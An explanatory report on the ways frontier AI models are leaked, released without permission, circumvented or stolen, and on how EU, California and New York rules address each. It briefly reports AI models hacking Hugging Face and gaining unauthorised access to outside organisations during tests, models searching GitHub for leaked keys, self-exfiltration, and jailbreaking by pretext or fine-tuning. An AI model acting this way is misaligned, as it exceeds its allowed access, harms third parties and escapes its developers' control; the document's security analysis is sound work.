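# How frontier AI models are leaked, released without permission, circumvented or stolen, and what protects against each

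## What there is to attack: weights, hosted access and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Providers, the companies that develop these models and make them available, mostly keep them on guarded servers and sell access to them, as Anthropic does with Claude and OpenAI with GPT. An employee may still publish the model, or a spy may copy it. An outsider may get into someone else's account, and an ordinary customer may find a prompt that gets the model to give help it should refuse. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to guard against all of these threats. No single defence is enough because the threats have different targets, the most valuable of which is the file containing the model's weights.

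### The weights

A frontier AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight or parameter. In training, a program feeds the network enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights a little whenever the output is wrong. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, describes two stages of training. Pretraining produces a raw model that is good at compressing text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it, among other things, to write code, solve science problems and act as a helpful and harmless assistant. Both stages adjust the same weights, so the finished file holds both the model's skills and the behavior it learned as an assistant. Anyone who has that file and the architecture (the plan for how the numbers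 fit together) can run the model.

At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Providers can shrink the files by storing the weights less precisely. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a large Chinese model from Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters at roughly 4 bits each. That comes to 1.4 terabytes, compared with 5.6 at 16 bits, though the published files total about 1.5. The American research organisation RAND (2024) also put frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow considerably. RAND thought this size helped defenders, since a large copy is easier to notice or block. Low-precision storage reduces that advantage.

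Filling such a file is expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that xAI trained its Grok 4 model with 246 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips. At a rental price of about $2 an hour, that comes to $490 million. Epoch inferred the hours from xAI's public statements, which are often vague, and Grok 4 may be among the more expensive models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, often far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Converting operations to dollars requires a guess at how close the chips run to their top speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent of top speed for pretraining on H100-class chips. At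 25 percent and $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $225 million.

Even that figure leaves out most of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the final training runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Someone who steals the weights benefits from that research without paying for it, but doesn't get the records of it.

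### Using a model and having it

Nearly everyone who uses Claude or GPT does so through hosted access. The model runs on a server, and users send it requests and receive only its answers, either in an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests. Some providers also let customers train a version for their own needs without giving them the weights. Because every request passes through machines the provider controls, it can filter questions and answers, watch accounts for signs of misuse, and ban their owners. It can also withdraw the model, which it could not do if customers held the weights. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, went out of service in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes an announcement of its return to a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls.

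According to RAND, a thief needs only two more things to use stolen weights: the architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. Running a model costs much less than training it, and RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Even a very large model can run without a data centre. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, and Stanciuc reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) that a compressed version runs on four recent Nvidia chips. Anyone who owns four of these chips can run the model with no filter unless they install one. Mistral can't see their questions, has no account to close and can't recall the copy.

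Mistral meant this to happen. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, so its provider deliberately gives up control. (Open source usually also means published training code and data, and a permissive licence.) The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes real benefits of open weights. Outsiders can study the model and test it for flaws, people with little money can adapt it to neglected languages, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the report stresses that release is irreversible. A site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can delete its own copy but not the copies people have already saved.

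Some open-weight models come close to the frontier. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 came third in one independent ranking in July, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A provider can also offer both open weights and hosted access. Mistral sells hosted use of Large 4 at $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, but a customer it banned could download the model and keep using it. RAND observes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, so theft and leakage are concerns for models that providers have kept closed.

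### Where the safeguards sit

A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Providers train some safeguards into the weights, run others as separate software around the model, and write others into the rules for accounts. A safeguard's location determines whether it remains in place when someone else runs the model on their own machine.

| Where it sits | Examples | When someone else runs the weights |
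|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Leaving dangerous material out of the training data; training the model to refuse harmful requests | Comes along with the file, but further training can undo much of it |
| Around the model | Filters on questions and answers; monitors that read the model's written reasoning | Disappears |
| In the account rules | Vetting of customers; terms of use; checks for misuse; bans | Disappears |

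The software around a model can greatly affect what users can do with it. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, with the same weights. The difference is that Fable 5 has an extra set of classifiers, programs that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities or speed up frontier AI development. When the cybersecurity classifiers detect such a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore does about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of cyber skill, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on tasks such as writing exploits. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would have the same model as Mythos 5, without the extra classifiers.

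Safeguards built into the weights are copied with the file, but some are easier to remove than others. Models learn to refuse requests through training, and more training can undo this. Bengio and colleagues describe how an attacker can fine-tune a model, giving it a short further round of training on chosen examples, until it complies. It is harder to add knowledge that the model never acquired. The same researchers report that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent this kind of tampering ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, possibly with some loss of useful abilities. For example, leaving out virology papers would make a model less useful to virologists as well as to bioterrorists.

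### The other assets

RAND focused on weights partly because it thought them easier to protect than the other assets. Hardly anyone needs to read the whole weights file to work with the model. Many more people have to know the architecture, and it is simple enough for an engineer to memorize. Training data can be only partly protected, since developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from firms that also sell to others. Developers also need to keep the source code for training and running the model confidential.

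Another target is algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to build. Denain and Wu reason that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a rival who learns the answer could reproduce the result for a fraction of the price. They admit that their evidence is thin. A company that follows others should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of its computing budget on final runs. Two Chinese companies behind the frontier give mixed support for this. MiniMax spent about 23 percent on final runs, compared with OpenAI's 10 percent, but Z.ai spent only 12 percent. What counts as a secret can also change. AI companies long guarded their pretraining loss, a measure of how well the raw model compresses text, until OpenAI's chief scientist published his company's curve in November 2026 and Kaplan published Anthropic's twelve days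 later.

Servers and credentials matter mostly because they give access to a model or its weights. An intruder who controls a machine on which the model runs may be able to copy the weights from it, and one who has a customer's access key can use the model in that customer's name. Servers can also be sabotaged. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. The project ranked most important was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. Hardware that protects weights, code and data while they are in use came fourth. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security.

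### One model from training to launch

The harm a lost model can do depends on its capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, reports that the model can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. By the start of June, the first 50 or so organisations to use it had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Those organisations were looking for holes in their own code, but criminals could use the same skill to break in. The other major worry is biological and chemical weapons, where Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic is judging its own products and may want them to sound powerful, but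 it also gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, largely because of the model's cyber skills.

The history of that model shows who can access a frontier model at each stage. During training, customers can't use the model, but its weights already exist in more than one version. Anthropic saves snapshots as it trains a model. To test for dangerous abilities, it also had a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview with no safeguards, which would be the most valuable version to a thief. The provider's own researchers and engineers are closest to the weights at this stage. Some providers rent the chips they train on, in which case staff at the company that owns the chips may also be close to the weights.

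Anthropic then opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff at large on 24 February 2026. It was concerned enough about the model to hold a 24-hour review first, which it had never done before. Outside testers, including government bodies, received access to evaluate the model.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a preview for partners intended to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and Fortune (2026) counted roughly 40 further organisations. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, on condition that they met its security requirements. These partners send requests to the model and do not receive the weights, but each has employees with logins whom Anthropic did not hire.

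Mythos Preview never had a public launch. Its successor, Mythos 5, became available to the public on 9 June as Fable 5, which has the same weights but places classifiers between the model and its users. The launch greatly increased the number of people who could query the model. The number who can copy the weights need not grow nearly as much, although a provider with more customers has to run the model on more machines.

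The model most worth stealing may be one the developer has not released. In early December 2026, Anthropic had three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 noted from charts Anthropic had just published that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude then on sale.

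## How the law names the threats, and four questions that tell them apart

The AI Act reserves its strictest rules on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk", largely frontier models, because they could do serious harm across the EU. The binding rule on their security is one short clause, Article 55(1)(d), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 55*. It requires providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but doesn't list the threats or define "adequate".

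The list is in *Recital 115* of the Act's preamble, which the European Commission publishes online. Under the recital, protection against malicious use or attacks should take account of accidental model leakage, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. It suggests securing the weights, algorithms, servers and data sets with both cyber and physical access controls.

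Recitals are the numbered paragraphs in a law's preamble where EU legislators give their reasons for it. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's articles. The Commission can therefore fine a company for failing to provide adequate cybersecurity protection, but not for breaching recital 115 itself. It can still use the recital to show what the legislators had in mind, so a provider that had done nothing about accidental leaks would struggle to argue that they are unrelated to cybersecurity.

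The list mixes methods, such as "cyberattack", with results, such as "model theft". Intruders can use a cyberattack to steal a model, use it without permission or sabotage it. Circumvention may involve no break-in. The list also omits cases in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's systems.

### How the Code rearranges the list

Most large providers deal with these duties through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that providers can use it to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and Moonshot AI are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

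Companies that don't sign the Code have the same legal duties but must show by other means that they meet them, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Providers may rely on codes of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*.

The *Code of Practice* (2025) splits up the recital's list. It places circumvention under Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, and unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft under Commitment 6, on security mitigations. Accidental leakage appears in neither commitment, but the glossary mentions it at the end of the definition of "insider threats".

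Under Commitment 5, signatories promise safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaking (using prompts designed to get past refusals) and fine-tuning the model. The suggested measures include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, screening questions and answers, and giving access to vetted users first. As the legal basis, the drafters cite Article 55 and the European Commission's *Recital 114*, which covers risk assessment and adversarial testing. They don't cite Recital 115, although it is the one that mentions circumvention.

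The move matters in practice because Commitment 6 has limits that Commitment 5 lacks. The security duties end once the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and they don't apply to a model weaker than one that anybody can download. The duty to make safeguards robust has neither exception. If Mistral publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk, it no longer has to secure them, but it still has to consider how easily people could remove the safeguards. That seems right, since the provider still chooses what to train into the model.

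More oddly, the glossary counts accidental model leakage as an insider threat, even though it defines insider threats as "hostile operations" by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources. Signatories must protect against insider threats, so they must also protect against accidental leaks, which Commitment 6 would otherwise not cover explicitly. But anyone who reads "insider threat" in its ordinary sense will think of spies and angry employees, and may plan only for those.

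### Four questions

Four questions distinguish most of these paths: whether anyone intended the incident, whether the person responsible had legitimate access, what the recipient ends up with, and whether the provider can undo it.

| Path | Did anyone intend it? | Legitimate access? | What the recipient holds | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental leakage | No | Yes | Whatever the mistake exposed: weights, code or documents | Only if nobody has copied it |
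| Unauthorised release | Yes | Yes, but no authority to release | Usually the weights | No, once copies spread |
| Unauthorised access | Yes | No | The model's answers, for as long as access lasts | Access yes, past answers no |
| Model theft | Yes | Usually not | The weights | Rarely, and the provider may not know |
| Circumvention | Yes | Usually, as a customer | Answers the model should have refused | The weakness perhaps, past answers no |

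The question about intent separates leakage from the other threats and shows whether the company faces an adversary. The question about access shows whether to look for the cause among the company's own staff and customers or outside. What the recipient holds determines how severe the harm can be, since a stolen login is worth far less than the weights. The last answer mostly follows from what the recipient holds, but it has its own column because it shows whether closing an account will help.

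Insiders are the hardest to classify. An employee who posts the weights publicly has made an unauthorised release, while one who copies them to take to a new employer has stolen them. Both acted deliberately, had legitimate access and left someone holding weights that the provider can't recall, so the four questions have the same answers in both cases. Telling them apart also requires asking who the copy was for. Selling the weights to a foreign intelligence service fits both descriptions, because the employee releases them without permission and the buyer steals them.

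### One model, lost five ways

A hypothetical provider has a new model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model's weights fill a 1.5-terabyte file.

An engineer moves the file to cloud storage so that a colleague can test it, and accidentally makes the folder public. On Saturday, a stranger finds the folder using software that scans the internet for open ones, and downloads everything. On Monday, the company closes the folder and finds one complete download in the logs, from an address it can't trace. The mistake would have done no harm if nobody had accessed the folder before it was closed.

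Suppose instead that the folder was private, and an employee who believes such models should belong to everyone posts the file on a file-sharing network. Her job required access to the weights but gave her no right to publish them. The company learns of it within hours and knows who did it, but that helps little because hundreds of people already have the file.

Or intruders trick an administrator into giving up a password. They spend three weeks in the network and copy the file in small pieces. They want the model for themselves, so no copy appears in public, and the company may never find out.

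In another version, the file stays with the company, which runs a preview of the model on a server with no login and gives the address to a few partners. An outsider guesses the address from the pattern of the company's other addresses and starts asking the model questions. When the company notices the strange traffic, it adds a login, which ends the outsider's access.

Finally, the company launches the model with safeguards. A paying customer tells the model that he is testing the defences of the hospital where he works, and it writes him an exploit it should have refused to write. He has violated the terms of use without breaking into any system. The company can ban him and adjust its filters, but he still has the exploit.

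If the hospital's systems went down the following week, knowing which of these had happened would not help its patients. The open folder, the post and the break-in all gave someone else the same file, with the same capabilities. But preventing them takes very different measures. A clearer warning on the folder settings would have stopped the engineer but not the employee. Better training against phishing might have kept the intruders out, but it would not have stopped the man who guessed the address, because he didn't need to deceive anyone. Locks on the weights would not affect a customer who never tried to get them.

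### Should rules treat the paths separately?

Rules should name each path separately because the paths have different causes and a control against one can leave another open.

A leak typically starts with haste or a confusing menu, an unauthorised release with a strong belief or a grievance, and a theft with a plan to get the weights. But incidents often have more than one cause. If an employee accidentally leaves a password in public code and someone uses it to copy the weights, the incident involves both a mistake and a theft. A rule that assigned every incident to exactly one path would be hard to apply, and investigators would spend time arguing over the label.

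The premise about controls is stronger, because it needs only one good example and the Code's measures include several. Encrypting stored weights protects them from someone who steals a disk, but not from an employee whose work requires the decrypted file. Background checks may reveal a job applicant's ties to a spy agency, but they don't screen out careless people. Limits on how fast an interface sends data slow the theft of weights through it, but a jailbreak may need only one short answer. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop a thief from copying it.

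Even so, that doesn't mean rules should name each path. Legislators could require a result and let companies work out how to achieve it, as they more or less did in Article 55(1)(d). Lists also go out of date. The Code's drafters had to add self-exfiltration, where a model transfers its own weights out, because legislators had not included it in the recital. A company can also work through a list without considering paths that aren't on it.

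Naming the paths would help regulators, because "adequate" security is hard to judge from outside and a company describing its own security will naturally dwell on the threats it has thought about. An official with a list can ask what would happen if someone set a folder to public, and then what would happen if a trusted researcher decided to publish the weights. The company can't easily answer both questions with the same general assurance. This supports naming the paths in supervision, and in guidance that officials can revise, more strongly than in the text of a statute.

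Security engineers could object that many controls protect against several threats at once. The same controls help against careless staff, disloyal staff, intruders and escaping models: multi-factor login, a register of every copy of the weights, alerts when someone moves weights to an unapproved device, and short lists of who may read them. A company that built a separate programme for each threat would waste money and probably leave gaps between the programmes.

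This is a good reason to buy shared controls first. Appendix 4 of the Code largely follows that approach, since its drafters organised most of it by what a measure should achieve, such as preventing unauthorised copying. But a company still needs to check the resulting controls against each path. In the thought experiment, an alert on copying might have caught the engineer, the employee and the intruders. It would not have gone off when the outsider questioned the preview or when the customer told his story about the hospital. A company that looked only at its list of controls could easily miss this gap.

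### What signatories must do

Commitment 6 begins with a Security Goal, in which the provider specifies the attackers its defences should withstand. The goal must cover insider threats, "non-state external threats" and any other attackers the provider expects, given its models' current and expected capabilities.

The Code defines non-state external threats as hostile operations by non-state actors roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These actors already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. The wording closely follows one of RAND's five classes of attacker. A serious criminal gang would fit the definition, and so would the intruders in the thought experiment.

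This minimum does not include the intelligence services of large states, which count as "other expected threat actors" only if the provider expects them. A company whose model can find unknown flaws in every major operating system would find it hard to argue that no government would want it. But the provider makes the first judgment, and it also pays for any defences that judgment requires.

Appendix 4 contains the measures that signatories should use to reach the goal. Some are ordinary good practice for any company, such as multi-factor authentication, filters against phishing and prompt software updates. The more specific measures protect weights that the provider has not released:

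- The provider keeps a secure register of every device and location that holds the weights, and restricts access to those devices, with an alert if anyone copies the weights to a device it doesn't manage.
- It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only for legitimate use, into memory that doesn't keep its contents when the power goes off.
- Where appropriate, it uses confidential computing, in which special hardware shields data even while a chip is working on it.
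- It approves each person and program that needs to reach the weights and reviews those approvals at least every six months.
- It reviews the software interfaces that touch the weights and hardens them, for example by limiting how fast they can send data out.

To guard against insiders, the appendix calls for background checks, training in how to recognise and report insider threats, and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) around models. Signatories must also check training data for signs of tampering. To check that these measures work, they hire outside reviewers where they lack the expertise themselves, stage mock attacks, pay for reports of flaws and keep a security team watching for alerts. A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in the Model Report it gives to the AI Office, the Commission department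 that supervises these models. The provider must also explain in the report how far its security aligns with outside guidance such as RAND's.

The appendix covers two of the five paths poorly. Its section on insider threats has few measures against carelessness by engineers, although the register and the copying alert elsewhere in the appendix would help. The guessed address is covered even less well. Commitment 6 covers unauthorised access, but most of the specific measures concern access to the weights, which the outsider never touches. The general requirement for strong identity and access management applies, at least on the provider's own network. It is less clear how much the provider must do about logins at a partner company.

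Some of the Code's other duties increase the number of people with access. Signatories must give independent evaluators adequate access to their most capable models after launch, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Evaluators can work through an API or on hardware that the provider supplies, so they need not receive the weights. The drafters recognised the risk and require suitable security for evaluations. The added risk is probably justified, because outsiders can hardly judge a model's dangers if safeguards hide them.

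The exemption from Commitment 6 covers any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model with publicly downloadable weights. Since the weights of Kimi K3 are public, the exemption could cover many models that companies still keep closed. But a model might be worse than Kimi K3 at mathematics and better at biology, and the Code has no method for deciding which is inferior overall. The comparison is between individual versions, so a provider might have to protect one version of a model and not another. Whether the exemption is wise depends on how much additional harm the theft of a weaker model could cause. The exemption limits only what signatories have promised under the Code, and Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exception.

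### When a company has to report

Under Commitment 9, signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The cybersecurity category expressly includes exfiltration of the weights, whether by the model itself or by someone else.

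The five days start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, not when the breach happens, so the intruders who spent three weeks in the network might have had the weights for a year before any deadline began. A reasonable suspicion, without proof, is enough to require an initial report. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

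The glossary defines exfiltration as accessing or transferring weights or related assets from secure storage, whether by the model itself or by an "unauthorised actor". The stranger who downloaded the file from the public folder seems to qualify, although a public folder may not count as secure storage. If nobody had visited the folder, the event would probably be a near miss, which the company should consider in its risk assessment but need not report within five days. The employee who posted the file is a less clear case, because she had permission to read the weights but not to publish them. The most sensible reading is that she became an unauthorised actor when she went beyond her permission. Anyone who downloaded her copy never had permission.

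California's rule is much narrower. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

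If thieves copied a frontier model and stored it for later, the theft alone would not trigger an incident report in California, whereas a signatory of the EU Code would have five days to report it. California's injury requirement spares the state from reports about harmless events, but it also delays the warning until after the harm, when officials can do less. For prevention, SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties.

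New York's legislature first chose a broader definition. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as it passed in June 2025, covered theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorised access and escape of a frontier model's weights. This list was close to the one in recital 115, with escape added. An event counted even if nobody was hurt, provided it gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to bring it nearer to California's law. The amended text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's definition closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

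These reporting rules hardly cover circumvention on its own. The customer who obtained an exploit would not trigger a report to EU or California regulators until it led to an incident. Customers try jailbreaks constantly, so reporting every one would overwhelm officials. But without those reports, regulators will learn about a weakness in a model's safeguards mainly through evaluations, or after someone has used it.

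### Enforcement in late 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Its first choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If these are not enough, it can demand information, request access to a model and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also request that a provider withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

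The detailed rules on access came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission may ask for source code, weights, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging that could track what the evaluators do. This protects the evaluation's independence, since a company that could watch the tests might prepare for them. But companies also use logs to notice when someone is copying the weights, so such an evaluation would need other protection while it lasted.

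The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies around the world received requests, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

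The inquiry soon focused mainly on two incidents from the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during testing. Anthropic said the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report, the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the office asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

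By late November the Commission had sent more questions. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that, according to its spokesperson, they covered the number of incidents, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk also summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They want the Commission to use all its powers, and they complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The criticism applies to Commitment 6, under which a provider sets its own Security Goal, decides whether it needs reviewers and can choose them itself.

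Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers who discussed the cases in October doubted that the Act covers them, but officials may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. Neither case involves stolen weights, but if the exemption covers everything before launch, the Act may do little to protect unreleased models from theft, and these are often a company's most valuable models. Signatories have promised more, because Commitment 6 applies throughout a model's life.

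## Accidental leakage

Accidental leakage happens when someone exposes a model, or something closely connected with it, by mistake. In the example of the engineer who made a folder public, only the engineer's mistake was leakage. The stranger who found the folder could have reported the mistake, so downloading the file was a separate, deliberate act.

Journalists and RAND use "leak" more loosely. RAND counts one and arguably two leading models as leaked, Meta's LLaMA and a model from Mistral, but people with legitimate access shared those files on purpose, so these were unauthorised releases. The EU's Code lists accidental leakage under insider threats, though the employees in the cases below meant no harm.

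Accidental leaks are common in every industry. RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 reported US data breaches, over 11 percent of which involved an organisation unintentionally disclosing its own information. At AI companies, the known accidents have mostly exposed documents, code and login details rather than model weights.

### The Mythos drafts

In March 2026, Anthropic left nearly 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search for and read them, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026). The files were in the software Anthropic used to manage its website, which iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened* identifies as a product called Sanity. The software gave each uploaded file a public web address unless the user changed a setting.

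Most of the files were discarded images and logos, but one was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had not yet made public. In the draft, Anthropic called it "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Another file described an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives.

Roy Paz of the security company LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge separately found the material. Fortune told Anthropic about it on 26 March, and Anthropic then closed public access. The draft may have been readable for about two weeks. *How Anthropic's CMS Misconfiguration Leaked the Claude "Mythos" Model* dates the exposure from 13 March, but the only source for that date is one little-known website.

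Anthropic blamed human error, which is only part of the explanation. When files are public by default, an employee who forgets to change the setting even once exposes them. The exposed files did not include weights, but outsiders learned that a model with unusual hacking skills existed and had finished training, which is useful to anyone deciding what to steal. Anthropic announced the model twelve days later.

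RAND describes how Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023 because an access token covered more than its creator intended. The data was about 25 times the size of Kimi K3's weights and included passwords, keys and backups of employees' computers.

### The source code of Claude Code

Days after the Mythos story, Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, a program that customers install on their computers to write software with a Claude model. Some of the product's abilities come from its "harness", the code that connects the model to other tools and limits what it may do. Anthropic keeps this code private. Companies usually scramble such code before they publish a program. When their engineers need to trace an error, they use a file called a source map to recover the original code.

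Anthropic included the source map in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code. Chaofan Shou, an intern at the startup Solayer Labs, noticed it and had posted a download link by 4:23 a.m. Eastern time on 31 March, according to VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026). The map let anyone rebuild about 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic removed the package, probably within about a day of releasing it, but *Inside Claude Code* reports that developers had already copied the code more than 40,000 times.

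The package contained no weights, and Anthropic said it contained no customer data or credentials, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026). Competitors could still study how the harness worked. Paz was more concerned that details of Anthropic's internal systems might help skilled attackers understand how the company deploys its models and get around the safeguards.

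Paz also thought that somebody had bypassed the normal release checks, which Anthropic denied. If the denial is true, the checks themselves failed to stop a 60-megabyte file that undid the scrambling. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with an early version of Claude Code in February 2025. It fixed that exposure, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026), but the problem came back thirteen months later. After the second leak, Anthropic said it was introducing measures to prevent a third, but didn't say what they were.

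### Keys in public code

An API key is a long password that a program sends with each request to show whose account it is using. Developers often save a key in a settings file next to their code, then forget to remove it before they publish the folder on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. RAND cites an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes saved to GitHub contain a key, password or other secret.

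An xAI employee exposed a key this way in 2025. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key worked for at least 60 private models, including unreleased versions of Grok and models that xAI had apparently adapted using data from SpaceX and Tesla. Anyone with the key could query these models, but the report does not indicate that the key exposed their weights.

GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, sent the employee an automatic alert on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, 59 days later, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. xAI told GitGuardian to submit the finding through a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws, and the code disappeared from GitHub a few hours later. GitGuardian had detected the leak, but the response failed. Taking down the code is also not enough, because anyone who has already copied the key can use it until the company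 cancels it.

The security company Wiz looked for such mistakes at the 50 private AI companies on a Forbes list. According to its *Exposure Report*, 65 percent had leaked working secrets on GitHub. Many were in places that ordinary scanners miss, such as old versions of files, employees' personal projects and deleted copies of projects. Wiz sells security products and gains from alarming results, and most companies on the list do not make frontier models. But in a deleted copy of a project, Wiz found a key to about 1,000 private models that an unnamed company kept on Hugging Face. This came closer to a leak of weights than anything at Anthropic or xAI, because Hugging Face stores the model files themselves and whoever found the key could probably have downloaded the weights.

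Nearly half of Wiz's warnings to companies failed to reach them or got no reply. Delay is becoming more dangerous because AI models, as well as people, can now search for leaked keys. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had searched GitHub for them during training (Kovacs, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*, 2026).

### Forgotten copies and early uploads

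Weights can leak through copies that the security team doesn't know about. RAND's examples include backups, snapshots left over from training, and a copy that a researcher needed for a few days and never deleted. These copies tend to have weaker protection than the main one, and they may be on equipment that someone later sells or loses. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It contained details of security patrols and plans for protecting the Queen. Someone could lose a drive containing a model's weights in the same way.

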